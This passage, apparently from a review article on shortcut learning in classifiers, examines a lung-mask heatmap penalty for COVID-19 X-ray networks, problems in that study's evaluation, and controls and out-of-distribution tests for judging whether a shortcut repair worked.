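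During training, the researchers compute a heatmap of the regions that support the network's answer. A second, small network learns to tell these heatmaps from lung masks, black-and-white maps of where the lungs are, which the dataset's creators made with segmentation software. The classifier then minimises

classification error + 0.5 × (penalty if the heatmap does not look like a lung mask).

The finished classifier needs no masks and runs as fast as before. The test used a public collection of X-rays labelled as COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia or normal. F1 is an accuracy score with a maximum of 1.

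| Network | F1 | Answers changed by rotating the picture | Share of heatmap outside the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.849 → 0.869 | 14.0% → 12.2% | 36.0% → 31.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.878 → 0.909 | 12.5% → 10.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.898 → 0.926 | 11.8% → 9.8% | 32.5% → 27.0% |

Six published X-ray classifiers improved by similar amounts. But the last column, which the paper uses to measure framing sensitivity, is close to what the training minimises, so a decrease was to be expected. A direct test would change the borders without changing the lungs. The paper announces such a test but reports no results.

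A network with better-placed heatmaps may also still base its predictions on the wrong features. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Here the second network receives only the heatmap or mask, not the X-ray, so it can detect whether a heatmap looks like lungs but not whether it matches that patient's lungs. A network that relies on the lung area may still use its contrast or sharpness, which can reveal the source of the image.

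The improvement in F1 is uncertain for another reason. The researchers enlarged the smaller classes to 5,000 pictures each with flipped, rotated, blurred or brightened copies, then divided the collection in half for training and testing. Viral pneumonia had only 1,345 original pictures, so about 73% of its examples were copies. The paper describes no step to keep all copies of an X-ray in the same half, so some may have appeared in both. The confusion matrix for DenseNet-121 also covers only 2,000 pictures, although the paper gives 9,000 as the size of each test set. Batchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that some errors occurred because the heatmap had become too narrow.

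### Telling a repair from damage

A lower score on the original test set is hard to interpret, because removing a shortcut and destroying useful signal would both lower it. A higher score does not prove success either, as the X-ray experiment shows. Tests on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label are more informative, because a repair that only destroys signal should lower accuracy there too. The four-group average of Bender and colleagues is such a test, and it rose after the repair. The In-the-Wild dataset serves a similar purpose for silence, which weakly predicts the opposite label there. Mild trimming lowered the error on this dataset for most layers of WavLM.

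Controls can separate the effect of a particular repair from the effect of interfering at all. Anders and colleagues also projected out random directions on the coloured digits. This lowered accuracy considerably, whereas removing the colour direction improved accuracy on coloured test digits. A similar control for trimming would cut the same amount of sound from somewhere other than the ends.

Tests on the four groups still require someone to know the cue, and unknown cues can be hard to find even in a simple case. Anders and colleagues placed a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A method that looks for unusual examples in a network's features did no better than guessing at finding the marked pictures, with an AUC of about 0.5. When they put the same square in pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes,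 the AUC was 1.0, because the pictures were out of place among the aeroplanes. A preprocessing artefact is more like the first case, since it appears in correctly labelled examples alongside real evidence. Grouping heatmaps revealed most of the colour shortcuts in the digits but missed one for the digit 8, although the network clearly used it.

Independently prepared data that does not share an unknown cue can show that a repair was incomplete, but not what to repair next.

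A repaired network may also start relying on another cue, as Wei and colleagues' video network may have done with camera motion after they removed the black borders. Repeating the original test will not detect this, because it checks only for the removed cue. The repaired network has to be searched for shortcuts again. The counterexample method does this in every round, because the generator searches for whatever now changes the classifier's answer. But a human teacher can judge only visible changes, and if a classifier had switched from a copyright tag to faint compression traces, the counterexamples might look identical to the originals.
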